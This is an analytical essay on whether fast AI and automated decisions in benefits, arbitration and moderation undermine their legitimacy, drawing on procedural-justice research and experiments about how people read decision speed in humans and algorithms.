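# Does decision speed undermine the legitimacy of AI adjudication and oversight?

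## What is legitimacy, and what does it mean for a decision to be fast?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now help decide individual cases that once had to wait for a person. They sort insurance and benefit claims, screen applicants and block online posts, and some produce a ruling within seconds of receiving a file. Speed is much of their appeal, because slow decisions hurt the people who wait for them. In the United States, 830,000 disability claims were pending in early 2026, even after the backlog had fallen by about a third since June 2024, according to the Washington Examiner's *Social Security cuts backlog for disability claims by 30%, agency says* (2026). But a refusal that arrives in four seconds may strike the person refused as careless, and it may also lack something that a fair decision needs. Each would be a different problem for the decision's legitimacy.

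### Standing and belief

Legitimacy is a decision-maker's right to decide, which gives people reason to accept a ruling even when they lose. Perceived legitimacy is the extent to which people believe that a decision-maker has that right. Scholars often call both "legitimacy". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), the sociologist Max Weber treated legitimacy as a matter of belief: a regime is legitimate when the people under it have faith in its authority because of tradition, devotion to a leader or trust in its laws. Most philosophers use the word for something that belief alone cannot confer. For Joseph Raz, an authority is legitimate if people comply better with the reasons that already apply to them by following its directives than by deciding for themselves. By that test, a benefits system could be legitimate because it applied the eligibility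 rules more accurately than the parties would, and its speed would matter only to the extent that it affected accuracy. Philosophers who base legitimacy on the procedure itself have more grounds to object to haste.

Richard Fallon, a scholar of American constitutional law, calls the two ideas moral and sociological legitimacy. *Originalism and Legitimacy* (2020), a discussion of his book, notes that an observer can describe a legal system as sociologically legitimate without endorsing it, but cannot call it morally legitimate without endorsing it. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) follows Weber in using the word to mean the widespread belief among people subject to power that its holders exercise it rightfully. Abiri's claim that a well-behaved AI system could still provoke a legitimacy crisis is therefore about perceived legitimacy. Abiri cites social media as a precedent,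 since it gave far more people a way to publish while its users asked by what right a handful of companies set the rules.

A decision-maker can be legitimate without being seen as legitimate. For example, a tribunal could have lawful authority and careful judges, but a false rumor could convince everyone that it is corrupt. Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness*, describe a milder version in software. A system can satisfy a formal criterion such as demographic parity, which requires that different groups receive favorable outcomes at the same rate, and still seem unjust to the people it affects. They present this as a starting point for a framework they are still building, and have not yet measured how often it happens.

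The reverse case, in which a person feels heard but cannot affect the outcome, is more troubling. In *Voice, Control, and Belonging*, MacCoun (2005) describes a settlement conference at which the lawyers had agreed on terms, but the plaintiff's lawyer feared that his client would refuse because she wanted her day in court. The judge put on his robe, led her into an empty courtroom and had her tell her story from the witness chair. She then agreed to the settlement, though nothing she said could have changed its terms. MacCoun notes that Tom Tyler, the psychologist whose work dominates research on how people judge legal procedures, has written that his theory of such reactions leaves open whether anyone should obey the law or its officials.

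The political theorist David Beetham did not accept so sharp a separation. He argued that power is legitimate when its holders can justify it in terms of their subjects' beliefs, so legitimacy depends partly on what people believe but is not the same as their approval. On this view, the false rumor about the tribunal would not count against its legitimacy, but a sincere and widely shared conviction that nobody should lose a livelihood without a hearing would. This is a reason to treat public reactions to AI rulings as evidence of whether the rulings are legitimate, but not as conclusive evidence.

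People who lose are the hardest to convince that a decision is legitimate, since winners have less reason to complain. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) reports a randomized experiment in which all 181 participants encountered policy decisions that went against their stated preferences. Those who explored a display of other people's experiences, collected by an AI interviewer, rated the decisions as more legitimate than those who did not, even though the outcomes were the same.

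Much of what shapes people's judgments of legitimacy falls under procedural justice, the fairness of how someone reaches a decision as distinct from the fairness of the result. It is usually divided into voice, neutrality, respect and trustworthy motives. Voice is the chance to put one's case to the decision-maker before the decision. Neutrality means applying the same rules to everyone, without bias. Respect covers courtesy and regard for a person's rights, and trustworthy motives are a sincere wish to consider the case and do right by the parties. Tyler, in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, groups voice and neutrality under the quality of decision-making, and respect and trust under the quality of treatment. Speed does not obviously threaten neutrality, and a machine may well be more consistent than a tired official. Speed is a greater threat to voice, because speaking takes time, and to trust,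 because a person who receives an instant answer may doubt that anyone considered the case.

### Who decides and who checks

Adjudication here means deciding an individual case by applying rules to facts, in a court, an agency, an arbitration or a company's complaints system. Oversight means checking a decision or action, with the power to stop or change it. People and AI systems can each do either job. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*, a service for two-party construction disputes argued only on documents, uses AI to adjudicate and people to check its work. The AI system summarizes the submissions, and the parties correct its summaries. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the system then drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews and can revise before it becomes final.

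AI systems also oversee people. For example, a bank's fraud software can halt a suspicious payment, and a filter can block a post just after its writer submits it.

Many fast official decisions involve no AI in the current sense. New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development defines an automated decision as one with no substantial human involvement, and allows such decisions to confirm a person's eligibility for a benefit or, in some circumstances, to stop the payments. In a July 2025 letter, the Ministry of Social Development (2025) wrote that it uses only simple rules-based mechanisms, not AI, to decide benefits. Australia's benefits agency, Services Australia, sets a different limit. In its *Automation and Artificial Intelligence Transparency Statement*, it commits to having a person make the final decision wherever AI assists, and to not using AI to process claims. A claimant whose payments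 stop overnight may not care which technology stopped them, and the questions about speed apply to both AI and rules-based systems.

### Four dimensions of algorithmic speed

Most writing on automated decisions concerns their input data or their results. *Decision Time* (Susser, 2022) examines their speed and divides it into four dimensions: duration, timing, frequency and lived time.

Duration is how long it takes to reach a judgment. It depends on how much information the decision-maker has to process and how quickly they can process it. COMPAS, a tool that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, instantly computes a score from the answers to a long written survey. Susser also observes that the conduct being judged has a duration. A post in which someone threatens to kill a friend looks like grounds for removal until later posts reveal that the friend had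 just lured the writer to a surprise party. A filter that removed the first post immediately would have been wrong, however well it analyzed the text, because the later posts had not been written yet.

Timing is when a judgment is made, above all whether it comes before or after the act. Speed makes it possible to judge beforehand in cases that need a fresh assessment each time, as with the bank payment. Susser worries that prevention becomes the default simply because it has become easy.

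Frequency is how often the judging happens. Borrowers could once expect their credit scores to change about monthly, but bureaus now adjust them continually. More frequent checks for a specific breach, such as leaving home while under house arrest, are simply more likely to catch it, but more frequent checks on a person overall change the nature of the assessment, because each slip registers at once and the person has less time to make up for it.

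Lived time is how the pace of decisions feels to the person being judged. Susser suggests, while acknowledging that this is speculation, that people are likely to experience very quick and very frequent decisions as impossible to understand or challenge, and may then refuse to accept them. This is a prediction about perceived legitimacy, which experiments can test. Susser does not hold that speed is bad in general. Americans expect legislatures to be slow and criminal trials to be speedy, so they might welcome software that sped up trials but would not welcome software that sped up legislation.

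### Five times, and one invented claim

These dimensions describe what automation changes across a whole system, but it helps to separate five intervals when following a single case. Processing time is how long a person or machine takes to produce the decision. Waiting time runs from filing a claim to receiving an answer. The response window is how long an affected person has to learn the case against them and answer it. Review time is how long a human reviewer spends on one machine decision. Correction time runs from a wrong decision until it is fixed.

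Suppose a woman claims a disability benefit. Her file sits in a queue for 60 days, then an officer spends 15 minutes on it and refuses the claim because a doctor's letter is missing. The 60-day wait gives her no chance to respond, because until the officer opens the file, nobody can tell her that the letter is missing.

Now the agency replaces the officer with a system that decides the same claim in 4 seconds. Processing is 225 times faster, but saving just under 15 minutes on one claim would barely shorten a 60-day wait. The wait falls sharply because the system decides 7,200 claims in an eight-hour day, compared with the officer's 32, which clears the queue.

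The agency still chooses the other intervals. It can issue the refusal at once, or write to the woman about the missing letter and hold the ruling for 30 days. If the refusal turns out to be wrong, the agency can correct it within a week or send her to a hearing, which can be slow. The Washington Examiner reported that cases at the hearing level of the American disability system took 265 days on average, the lowest figure in two decades. The table below uses that average for the slow correction, and all its other figures are invented.

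| Who decides | Processing time | Response window | Waiting time | Correction time | From filing to payment if the refusal is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer | 15 minutes | none | 60 days | 265 days | 325 days |
| System | 4 seconds | none | 4 seconds | 7 days | 7 days |
| System | 4 seconds | none | 4 seconds | 265 days | 265 days |
| System | 4 seconds | 30 days | 30 days | 7 days | 37 days |
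| System | 4 seconds | 30 days | 30 days | 265 days | 295 days |

All four versions of the system could be advertised as "instant", but a wrongly refused claimant gets her money after a week in one and after nearly ten months in another. The last column also understates the benefit of the response window, because its figures are calculated as if her reply makes no difference. If she sends the letter on the tenth day, the wrong refusal never goes out. A 30-day window makes everybody wait longer, but it also means some people never need a correction.

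The table omits review time because no officer checks the ruling in any of these versions. If the agency had one officer approve every decision before it went out, the officer would have 4 seconds per claim to keep up with 7,200 claims in eight hours. If the officer took 15 minutes per claim, the queue would return.

In real systems too, a quick machine does not necessarily produce a quick result. The American Arbitration Association advertises that its AI arbitrator shortens the time to resolution by 20 to 25%, a useful but modest saving, as expected when the parties must check the machine's account and a human arbitrator must evaluate the case. Time saved at the start can also be lost later through what Susser calls displacement, in which hasty first decisions lead more people to appeal and the work of careful judgment moves to a later stage where it is harder to see.

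### Why seconds do not measure thought

A ruling made in four seconds can still involve a lot of computation, although a person could do almost nothing with a case in that time. Someone reading 250 words a minute would need more than six and a half hours to read a 200-page file of about 100,000 words. A language model, the type of AI system that works on text, can take in such a file in seconds because it processes many words at the same time. It writes its output piece by piece, so a longer chain of written reasoning takes longer. But an agency can run ten copies of the model side by side, have each draft a ruling, and compare the drafts. Ten copies working for four seconds do 40 seconds of computing in total. The arbitration system has what Mayer Brown calls a multi-agent architecture, which means that several AI components divide the work.

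Elapsed time can also overstate how much reasoning a system did. A crowded server or a deliberate pause adds seconds but no reasoning, and a crude program that compares one income figure with one threshold might take 4 seconds to answer, nearly all of it waiting for a database. Time can also change when the reasoning doesn't, since the same model on a chip twice as fast goes through the same steps to the same ruling in half the time. A 4-second answer is therefore equally consistent with a thorough analysis and a trivial one. Total computing, summed over all the copies, is a somewhat better measure of effort, but a model can use a great deal of it on an irrelevant point. Judging how well a system considered a claim requires looking at what it read, which arguments it tested and how often it gets such claims wrong.

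However, more computing cannot supply a fact that is not yet in the file. The doctor's letter is in a drawer at the clinic, so ten copies of the model will miss it just as one does. The woman needs a response window measured in days to produce the letter, however fast the model runs.

Whether speed lowers perceived legitimacy and whether it lowers legitimacy itself are therefore separate questions. Researchers can test the first by showing people the same ruling with different processing times and asking how fair it seems. The second is whether the woman has less reason to accept a 4-second refusal than a 15-minute one, however she feels about either, and no survey can settle it. The answer depends on what decision-makers owe the people they rule on, and on whether fast systems in practice leave those people able to reply and get mistakes fixed. Claimants might resent a 4-second refusal from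 an agency that gives them a month to respond and fixes its errors within a week, yet be content with an agency that does neither if its letters are polite.

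## Do people care how long a decision takes?

Psychologists began studying why people accept some unwelcome decisions and reject others long before AI systems made decisions. They drew up several lists of what makes a procedure seem fair, and the best-known ones don't include speed. Researchers who later asked about time directly got mixed answers, and most asked about waiting.

### The classic criteria

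The field began with *Procedural Justice* (1975), by the social psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker. According to Diamond and Zeisel's review of the book, Thibaut and Walker ran laboratory experiments comparing the adversary trials of England and America, in which each side presents its own case, with the inquisitorial trials of continental Europe, in which the court directs the inquiry. Outlaw, Colquitt and colleagues report in *How Fair versus How Long* (2019) that participants thought a trial fairer when two attorneys each argued for one side than when a single attorney represented both.

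Thibaut and Walker's explanation was control. They distinguished control over the decision from control over the process, meaning a say in what evidence and arguments the judge hears, and held that people will give up control over the decision if they keep enough control over the process. Valkeapää (2014), in *Values, Fairness and Legitimacy in the Context of Finnish Forest and Nature*, notes that their measure of process control covers whether people had enough time to present their case. That question concerns the time people are given, not how long the judge then takes to think.

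The psychologist Gerald Leventhal proposed the most widely used list of rules for a fair procedure in 1980. A procedure should treat people consistently, suppress bias, rely on accurate information, represent the people it affects, provide a way to correct bad decisions and meet ethical standards. Leventhal did not measure anything and called the rules speculative until research could be done, but Valkeapää observes that scholars kept using the same six for more than 30 years. None of the rules is about speed, although some take time to follow.

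In *The Social Psychology of Procedural Justice* (1988), Allan Lind and Tom Tyler reviewed the research and argued that control was only part of the explanation. People also read their treatment as a sign of their standing in the group, so a respectful hearing has value even if it changes nothing. This would explain why the plaintiff in MacCoun's anecdote accepted a settlement after telling her story from the witness chair. Lind and Tyler did not make speed a criterion either, but their theory allows speed to matter, because a person could take a brusque, hurried refusal as a sign that she does not count for much.

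Tyler's *Why People Obey the Law* (1990) connected these judgments to behavior. He surveyed 1,575 Chicago residents by telephone and interviewed about half of them again a year later. He asked how often they broke everyday laws, such as those against speeding, littering and shoplifting, whether they felt obliged to obey the law, and how the police and courts had treated them. People who saw the authorities as legitimate reported breaking the law less often, and this view predicted compliance better than their estimate of the risk of getting caught. Fair treatment raised their view of the authorities. They judged fairness by whether officials were honest and unbiased, how hard officials tried to be fair, whether people could state their case and whether someone could correct errors. Speed was again not among these criteria. Compliance was self-reported, so it is probably overstated.

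### Injured people in court

A team at RAND, an American research institute, looked for an effect of delay by interviewing people involved in real personal injury cases in three state courts (Lind, MacCoun and colleagues, 1990, *In the Eye of the Beholder*). Their RAND report, *Perception of Justice* (1989), puts the sample at 286 plaintiffs and defendants, with 122 in Fairfax County, Virginia, 90 in Prince George's County, Maryland, and 74 in Bucks County, Pennsylvania. Some cases had gone to trial and others to an arbitration hearing run under the court's program. The rest had settled, either at a conference with a judge or privately.

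Litigants' views of how fair the procedure was and their satisfaction with the result had little to do with how long the case took, how much it cost or what the outcome was. They depended mostly on whether the procedure met the litigants' own idea of fairness and whether the result and the cost matched their expectations. Litigants rated trials and arbitration hearings as fairer than private settlements, apparently because they felt a hearing treated their case with more respect. Those who settled at a judge's conference were less satisfied with the result than those who settled privately, since the result was more likely to fall short of their expectations.

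The litigants wanted a dignified, careful and unbiased hearing, and had little interest in informal or simplified procedures. They liked arbitration because they found it dignified and careful, not because it was informal. In the same report, the team warned courts not to cut costs and delay at the expense of the qualities that litigants valued more. For *Lay Expectations of the Civil Justice System*, O'Barr and Conley interviewed small claims plaintiffs as they filed their cases and found them at least as concerned with process as with substance.

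Shorter waits alone would probably not have made these litigants feel more fairly treated, which is discouraging for an agency hoping that quick rulings will win people over. But the study doesn't show whether a ruling can be too quick, because it covered ordinary courts, where nobody got a judgment within seconds. The litigants wanted a careful hearing, which suggests that they might have objected to a judgment that fast.

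### Too slow and too fast at work

Research on workplaces has found that time matters more. In 1983 Robin Lissak and Blair Sheppard asked managers and other workers to recall disputes and say what had made the procedures for resolving them effective. According to Outlaw and colleagues, they mentioned timeliness more often than impartiality, accuracy or voice. Three years later Edith Barrett-Howard and Tyler found that students considered fairness about twice as important as speed. The two results may be compatible, because people can want a dispute to end quickly without thinking that speed made the settlement fair. A 2010 survey by Tyler and David Markell on land-use decisions found no link between slowness and whether people accepted a procedure, but it is weak evidence about slowness itself because it combined slowness with other concerns in a single score.

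Outlaw and colleagues studied time separately. They defined procedural timeliness as the degree to which a procedure starts and finishes within an acceptable time frame, and measured it with three questions, such as whether the length of procedures was appropriate. Their field study covered 211 pairs of American employees and supervisors. The employees rated how their supervisor made decisions about matters such as pay and promotion. Four weeks later, they reported how much they trusted the supervisor and how anxious or angry the supervisor made them. After another four weeks, the supervisors rated how much each employee helped beyond what the job required.

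Employees who thought that procedures took an acceptable time trusted their supervisors more and felt less anxious and angry, even after the researchers controlled for how fair the employees thought the procedures were. Those feelings predicted how much they helped. Michael Baer, one of the researchers, told ASU News for *Speedy decisions as critical in the workplace as in the courtroom* that timeliness predicted trust, anxiety and anger better than fairness did. The paper's estimates support this for anxiety but not for trust. The indirect effect on helping through trust was 0.19 for fairness and 0.12 for timeliness. The sample had also shrunk considerably from the 811 employees who completed the first survey.

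An experiment tested cause and effect by asking 479 online participants to imagine working at a professional services firm and waiting for a supervisor to decide on a raise or a request to attend a training seminar. The researchers described the supervisor as fairly accurate, consistent and unbiased in every version, and randomly varied whether the process was much too short, appropriate or much too long, and whether the answer was yes or no. Timeliness affected trust, anxiety, distress and commitment to the supervisor whether or not participants got what they wanted. Only the effect on anger depended on the result, with poor timing angering people less when the answer was yes. Baer said that people who won were still upset if it took a long time. He added that a boss who refuses a raise 15 minutes after the request leaves the employee wondering whether the boss gave it any thought.

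However, the experiment told participants in the "too short" version only that the process seemed "excessively rushed", not how long the decision took. It therefore shows that people react badly to a process they consider hasty, but not how quick a decision must be before they consider it hasty. Participants rated the rushed process 2.30 on a five-point timeliness scale and the sluggish one 1.82, compared with 4.65 for the appropriate one. The effects on anger and distress were weaker for the raise, which the researchers treated as the more standardized decision. If the same held for government benefits, where the rules leave officials less discretion, claimants might care less about speed than employees do. The evidence is thin, because participants saw only a slight difference in standardization between the two decisions.

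Valkeapää found a similar pattern in survey responses from 846 Finns, who rated how quickly decisions about the country's forests were made, how fair the process was and how legitimate they found forest policy. Perceived fairness was lowest at the extremes of speed. In the fitted curve, it peaked at a speed rating of about 3.2 on a scale from 1 to 5, slightly quicker than the midpoint. Speed influenced perceived legitimacy only through fairness, and it explained no more than about 8% of the variation in fairness ratings. Valkeapää attributes the pattern to slow processes prolonging uncertainty and very fast ones making people doubt their quality. These were opinions about national policy, though, and few respondents would have had a personal case at stake.

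### Delay and punishment

Delay can change the decision itself. *Time and Punishment* (Kundro, Nurmohamed and colleagues, 2023) analyzed 150,392 felony sentences in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, and 10,380 punishment decisions for misconduct by New York police officers. The longer a case took to resolve, the harsher the punishment, even after the researchers controlled for the type of offense and other factors.

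Records like these cannot rule out every hidden difference between slow and fast cases, so the team also ran six experiments with 6,029 adults. The Association for Psychological Science's *Doing Time* describes several. In one, 450 people read about Jamie, a shoplifter whom the police arrested either within 24 hours or after 30 days. They recommended an average sentence of 10 months for the quick arrest and just over 12 for the late one. The gap remained when the researchers made clear that a technical fault had caused the delay. In another, 815 people read that Jamie had stolen $1,000 from a charity to make a car payment. They recommended an additional fine of $3,150 if the court seized the car on the day the trial ended, and $4,910 if a backlog let Jamie keep it for six more months.

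*Why Delays in Delivering Justice Lead to Harsher Sentencing*, in Scientific American, attributes the harsher punishments to a sense of unfairness. The researchers also measured outrage and the wish to deter others, but only the belief that the offender had gained unfairly from the extra time consistently accounted for the harsher punishments. In the last experiment, 3,062 people read about an act of vandalism for which Jamie would go to prison either the next day or, because of overcrowding, in six months. If the judge did not know about the overcrowding, participants suggested an average fine of $900 for the short delay and $2,550 for the long one. When they read that the judge had already taken the delay into account, the figures were $790 and $840. People stopped objecting to the same wait once someone in authority had allowed for it.

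Faster courts do not necessarily produce better results, as Salt Lake City found. In 2011 it created a court to deal quickly with defendants who pleaded guilty to misdemeanors and lesser felonies. University of Utah researchers compared 726 of its cases with 361 similar cases from the regular court. The fast cases took 27 days and the others 147, but defendants in the fast court reoffended 48% sooner, and the city closed the program. The hurried process may have weakened respect for the law, as Tyler's work would suggest. The researchers suggested instead that a long court process is itself a punishment, so the fast court punished people less. Reoffending rates alone can't show which explanation is right.

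### Waiting time and processing time

These studies all concern waiting time, or people's impression of the overall pace of a procedure. The worry about AI concerns processing time, which the person affected usually cannot see. An employee who waits four weeks for an answer about a raise does not know whether her supervisor thought about it for four weeks or for ten minutes. But if the answer comes in 15 minutes, she knows her supervisor spent no longer than that on it. This upper limit on thinking time is why a quick refusal from a person stings. The same limit applies to a machine, but we can infer much less from it.

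Some of the evidence still applies to AI decisions. People resent long waits, so a system that answers within a day starts with an advantage over an office with a 60-day queue. The evidence from the RAND litigants also suggests that this advantage will not make up for a process that seems careless or disrespectful. Outlaw and colleagues suspect that people judge a procedure's length against what they expect. If they are right, a claimant who has heard about two-month queues may find a 4-second ruling jarring, while someone used to instant loan decisions may not. Reactions to speed will then change as people get used to it, and an experiment run today may not predict reactions in five years.

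Other findings apply poorly to AI adjudication. The Kundro experiments measured how onlookers punish a wrongdoer who seems to have profited from delay, whereas a disability claimant loses by it. None of the studies told people that a decision had taken seconds, and none kept the wait constant while varying the time spent on the decision. That comparison matters most for AI, because an agency could let its system rule in 4 seconds and send the letter a week later. Separate research examines what people infer from a decision's speed when they know it.

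### Does the procedure matter, or only winning?

Much of the research on procedural justice relies on surveys that ask the same people how fair a procedure was and what they think of the authority behind it. These answers could be correlated because fair treatment builds respect, but also because people who already trust the courts give judges the benefit of the doubt, or because people who won remember the hearing fondly. Tyler's second round of interviews let him control for what people had thought a year earlier, but not for every other difference between those who felt well treated and those who did not.

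Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996), in *An Integrative Framework*, reviewed 45 independent samples and found that procedural justice affected people's reactions more when the outcome was unfair or unfavorable, and that outcomes mattered more when the procedure was poor. In political settings, whether a result suits people is an important predictor of whether they call the process fair. If a survey does not separate winners from losers, researchers can mistake satisfaction with the result for a judgment about procedure.

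Experiments answer part of this criticism, because with random assignment, prior trust cannot explain the difference between groups. Thibaut and Walker randomly assigned people to different procedures in the laboratory, and Outlaw and colleagues randomly varied both timeliness and who won. The most instructive experiment for instant rulings is by Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley (1990), in which students had to meet a performance target set by the experimenter. Some gave their opinion before the experimenter set the target, some only afterward, when it was too late to change anything, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but even those who spoke too late thought it fairer than those who never spoke did. Part of the effect of voice therefore does not depend on influence.

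However, a student given an unwelcome target in a laboratory has less to lose than a claimant with rent to pay. The experiments show that procedure can change how people see a decision, but not that it matters more than the money.

### Two instant refusals

Suppose the agency from the earlier example refuses the woman's disability claim in 4 seconds and never tells her that the doctor's letter is missing. The research predicts that she will think this unfair, mainly because she had no say. Making her wait 60 days for the same silent refusal would probably not help much, and might make things worse because she would also resent the delay. The Finnish survey and the workplace experiment suggest that haste would do further harm, but probably less than silence. Claimants approved in 4 seconds should mostly be pleased, so a survey that combined them with those refused could make the agency look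 better than it deserves.

Now suppose that the agency writes to her first, gives her 30 days to reply, and lets the system rule 4 seconds after her answer arrives. She waits half as long as before, and letting her reply first should secure most of the benefit that researchers found in hearings, but Tyler found that a chance to speak makes a procedure seem fairer only if people believe that the decision-maker considered what they said. A refusal 4 seconds after she sends a letter from her doctor gives her little reason to believe that. The research on courts and workplaces cannot show how many claimants would react this way, because the people in it dealt with human judges and bosses. Experiments on hearings before AI judges come closer to her situation.

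In a simpler version, the system would refuse her claim immediately and then invite comments that could not change the ruling. The 1990 experiment suggests that inviting comments would by itself improve the agency's fairness ratings, at least until claimants noticed that the comments had no effect.

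## What do people infer from a quick or a slow decision?

People who know how long a decision took have to guess why it took that long. A long pause might indicate care, doubt or a frozen computer, and a quick answer might indicate mastery or indifference. Psychologists first studied how people make these guesses about each other, and their findings only partly apply to machines.

### Effort and certainty

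People often judge quality by how much effort seems to have gone into something, which psychologists call the effort heuristic. *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans, 2020) describes a 2004 study in which Kruger and colleagues asked people to judge two paintings by the same artist. One group read that the artist had spent 18 hours on the first painting and 4 hours on the second, and another group read the reverse. Both groups gave the higher rating to the painting that had supposedly taken 18 hours.

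The effect does not always appear. When Ziano and colleagues repeated two of the 2004 experiments in 2023, the one with paintings held up, but the one with a poem failed at first and gave mixed results after they revised it, according to FORRT's *The effort heuristic*, an entry in a catalog of replications. *Of great art and untalented artists* (Cho and Schwarz, 2008) found that the inference from effort to quality is easy to change. People were more likely to treat an artist's effort as a sign of quality after exposure to the idea that good art takes effort than after exposure to the idea that it takes talent.

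People can also infer someone's motives from how long they take to decide. Critcher, Inbar and Pizarro (2012), in *How Quick Decisions Illuminate Moral Character*, told 119 people about Justin and Nate, who each found a wallet full of cash in a parking lot. Justin decided quickly what to do, and Nate decided only after long deliberation. Some participants read that both men handed in the wallet, and others read that both kept the money. Participants thought worse of Justin than of Nate when both kept the money, and better of him when both handed it in. They took Justin's speed to mean that he was certain, rating his certainty at 6.17 on a seven-point scale and Nate's at 2.33. Controlling for perceived certainty eliminated the difference between the two men's character ratings.

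In a second experiment, 553 students read about Pamela, a struggling mother whose rich employer offered to triple her salary if she let him adopt her son. She suspected, without proof, that he meant the boy harm. Pamela accepted or refused after either 3 seconds or 3 days. The students condemned her more for accepting quickly than for accepting slowly. They thought slightly better of her if she refused quickly, but that difference was small enough to be due to chance.

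In 2000, Philip Tetlock and colleagues had reported that people judged a hospital director more harshly the longer he weighed a sick child's life against the cost of surgery, whichever way he decided. Critcher and his co-authors repeated the version in which the director lets the child die, using the same wording with 181 students, and got the opposite result. Students wanted to punish him more if he had decided quickly (4.15 on a nine-point scale) than if he had struggled (3.39).

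People can draw both kinds of inference from a ruling on a benefit claim. An official who decides whether a back injury prevents someone from working has to weigh evidence, so a quick ruling may look lazy. The official also has power over a person in need, so a quick refusal may suggest that the official felt no reluctance. A quick approval suggests little effort but also goodwill, and the claimant who gets the money has less reason to dwell on the effort. She might still mind a little, since in the workplace experiment by Outlaw and colleagues, haste lowered employees' trust in their supervisor even when the answer was yes.

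Long deliberation might also weaken an official's authority. If people take slowness as a sign of doubt, a rejected claimant who hears that the office debated her case for weeks may conclude that she nearly won, and appeal. None of these experiments tested this.

### The right amount of thought

People do not always think better of a person for taking longer to decide. In *Thought Calibration*, Kupor, Tormala and colleagues told 116 undergraduates about Ted, who took either 30 seconds or nearly 10 minutes to choose between two microwaves. For some readers the microwaves differed only in color, and for others in several features that were hard to compare. When the choice was hard, readers thought Ted had decided better if he took nearly 10 minutes. When it was easy, they leaned toward the 30-second decision, but that difference could be due to chance.

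The team's second experiment used blackjack, in which players try to get as close to 21 points as possible without going over. A player named Steve held either 5 points, when taking another card is obviously right because it can't put him over 21, or 15 points, when another card might lose him the game. He always took the card, after thinking either very hard or hardly at all. Participants were more willing to follow his future advice if he had thought hard with 15 points or hardly at all with 5. Their beliefs about whether he had thought the right amount accounted for this pattern.

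These experiments suggest that people credit a decider for taking time only when they think the task is hard for that decider. An accountant looks careful for spending an hour on a complicated tax return but incompetent for taking that long to add two numbers. The evidence that people penalize slowness on easy decisions is weaker than the evidence that they reward it on hard ones, because only some measures showed a clear penalty. This matters for automation because people do not expect the same tasks to be hard for a person and for a machine.

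### Slow people and slow algorithms

Across seven studies with 1,928 participants, Efendić and colleagues found that people generally judged slow predictions to be more accurate than quick ones when they came from a person, but less accurate when they came from an algorithm.

In the first study, 304 people imagined working as university admissions officers who had to predict how well applicants would do. Each consulted either a colleague or a statistical algorithm named StatCast, and read how quickly a prediction had arrived, for example "immediately" or "after a long pause". In the second, 302 people did the same for a company's future sales and saw the predicted figures. Both studies produced the reversal. People also said they would be more willing to adopt the colleague's predictions when they were slow and the algorithm's when they were quick.

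The effects were small in the first two studies, especially for the algorithm. Slowness raised the perceived accuracy of the colleague's predictions by 0.25 standardized units in the first study and 0.15 in the second, and lowered the perceived accuracy of the algorithm's by 0.11 and 0.14. By convention, 0.2 counts as a small effect. The third study, with 486 people, found a much larger effect for the colleague, whose slow predictions averaged 4.85 on a seven-point scale and whose quick ones averaged 3.34. The algorithm's averaged 4.69 when slow and 4.91 when quick, so the difference was about seven times as large for the colleague. The accuracy question in the third study reminded people of the delay, which may have enlarged both differences.

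The third study also tested the explanation. About 81% of participants asked about humans said that forecasting sales was difficult for humans, and about 79% of those asked about algorithms said that it was easy for algorithms. Participants assumed that a slow prediction had taken more effort, whether it came from a colleague or an algorithm. They took the colleague's extra effort as a sign of accuracy, and this statistically accounted for the whole advantage of the colleague's slow predictions. Perceived effort had no relationship with the algorithm's perceived accuracy.

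If people see effort as irrelevant for an algorithm, that explains why they don't rate a slow one higher, but not why they rate it lower. Efendić and colleagues speculate that people might take slowness as a sign of a bug, though they did not test this. Their sixth study is consistent with the idea. In it, 200 people rated how likely they were to disregard the algorithm and ask a colleague, averaging 3.90 out of 7 after a slow prediction and 3.48 after a quick one. Another 50 people who read nothing about timing averaged 3.54, almost the same as after a quick prediction. People seem to expect software to be quick, so they judge it no better for being quick but worse for being slow.

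The fourth pair of studies varied difficulty directly, with 100 people in each. Participants learned that a forecast rested on either nine or ten useful pieces of information, which made it easy, or only one or two, which made it very difficult. When the task was difficult, they rated slow forecasts as more accurate than quick ones. When it was easy, they rated quick forecasts as more accurate in one study, and speed made no difference in the other. The effect of difficulty did not differ detectably between the colleague and the algorithm, but with only about 50 people judging each, the studies could easily have missed a moderate difference.

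The fifth and seventh studies used an actual algorithm's forecasts for English football matches. In one, each participant saw 12 forecasts, either all slow or all quick. The slow forecasts scored lower, and the gap grew with experience, from 0.44 points on the first match to 0.78 by the twelfth. In the other, 200 people saw how many seconds each forecast took, roughly 1 to 3 for quick forecasts and 11 to 13 for slow ones, then picked three forecasts and earned 5 pence for each that came true. They chose quick forecasts 63.5% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if they had no preference. Americans, who knew less about the league, favored quick forecasts more than British participants did. This suggests that people use speed as a clue when they have little other information, as most claimants do when dealing with an official system.

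However, the pattern does not hold for every algorithm. When Efendić and colleagues described the forecaster as having average expertise in a supplementary study, people rated slow forecasts as more accurate whether they came from a person or an algorithm. The label may have made the task seem harder for the algorithm, as the difficulty explanation would predict, but the experiment was not designed to test that.

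A delay can also change how well people use an algorithm. In *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy*, Park, Barber and colleagues (2019) gave people simple visual recognition tasks with advice from an algorithm, and varied how quickly the advice arrived. When it came more slowly, participants followed good algorithms more and bad algorithms somewhat less, so the delay helped them tell good algorithms from bad ones rather than making every algorithm seem accurate. In interviews, some said they had used the wait to reflect on the task and compare their own way of estimating with the algorithm's. Park's (2020) thesis on the same experiments, *Re-examining the role of time in human-algorithm interaction*, presents slowness as an opportunity for deliberate thinking.

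This seems to conflict with the football study because the two measured different things. Efendić's participants read that a prediction had been slow, so they could use its slowness only as a clue about the algorithm. Park's participants had to wait, and thought about the problem meanwhile. Waiting therefore benefits whoever uses the advice. In a parole decision, one of the cases Park and colleagues have in mind, an official who waits for the algorithm may judge its advice better. The prisoner gains only if the official's decision improves, and may never know how long the official or the algorithm took.

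### Chatbots that pause and answers that appear at once

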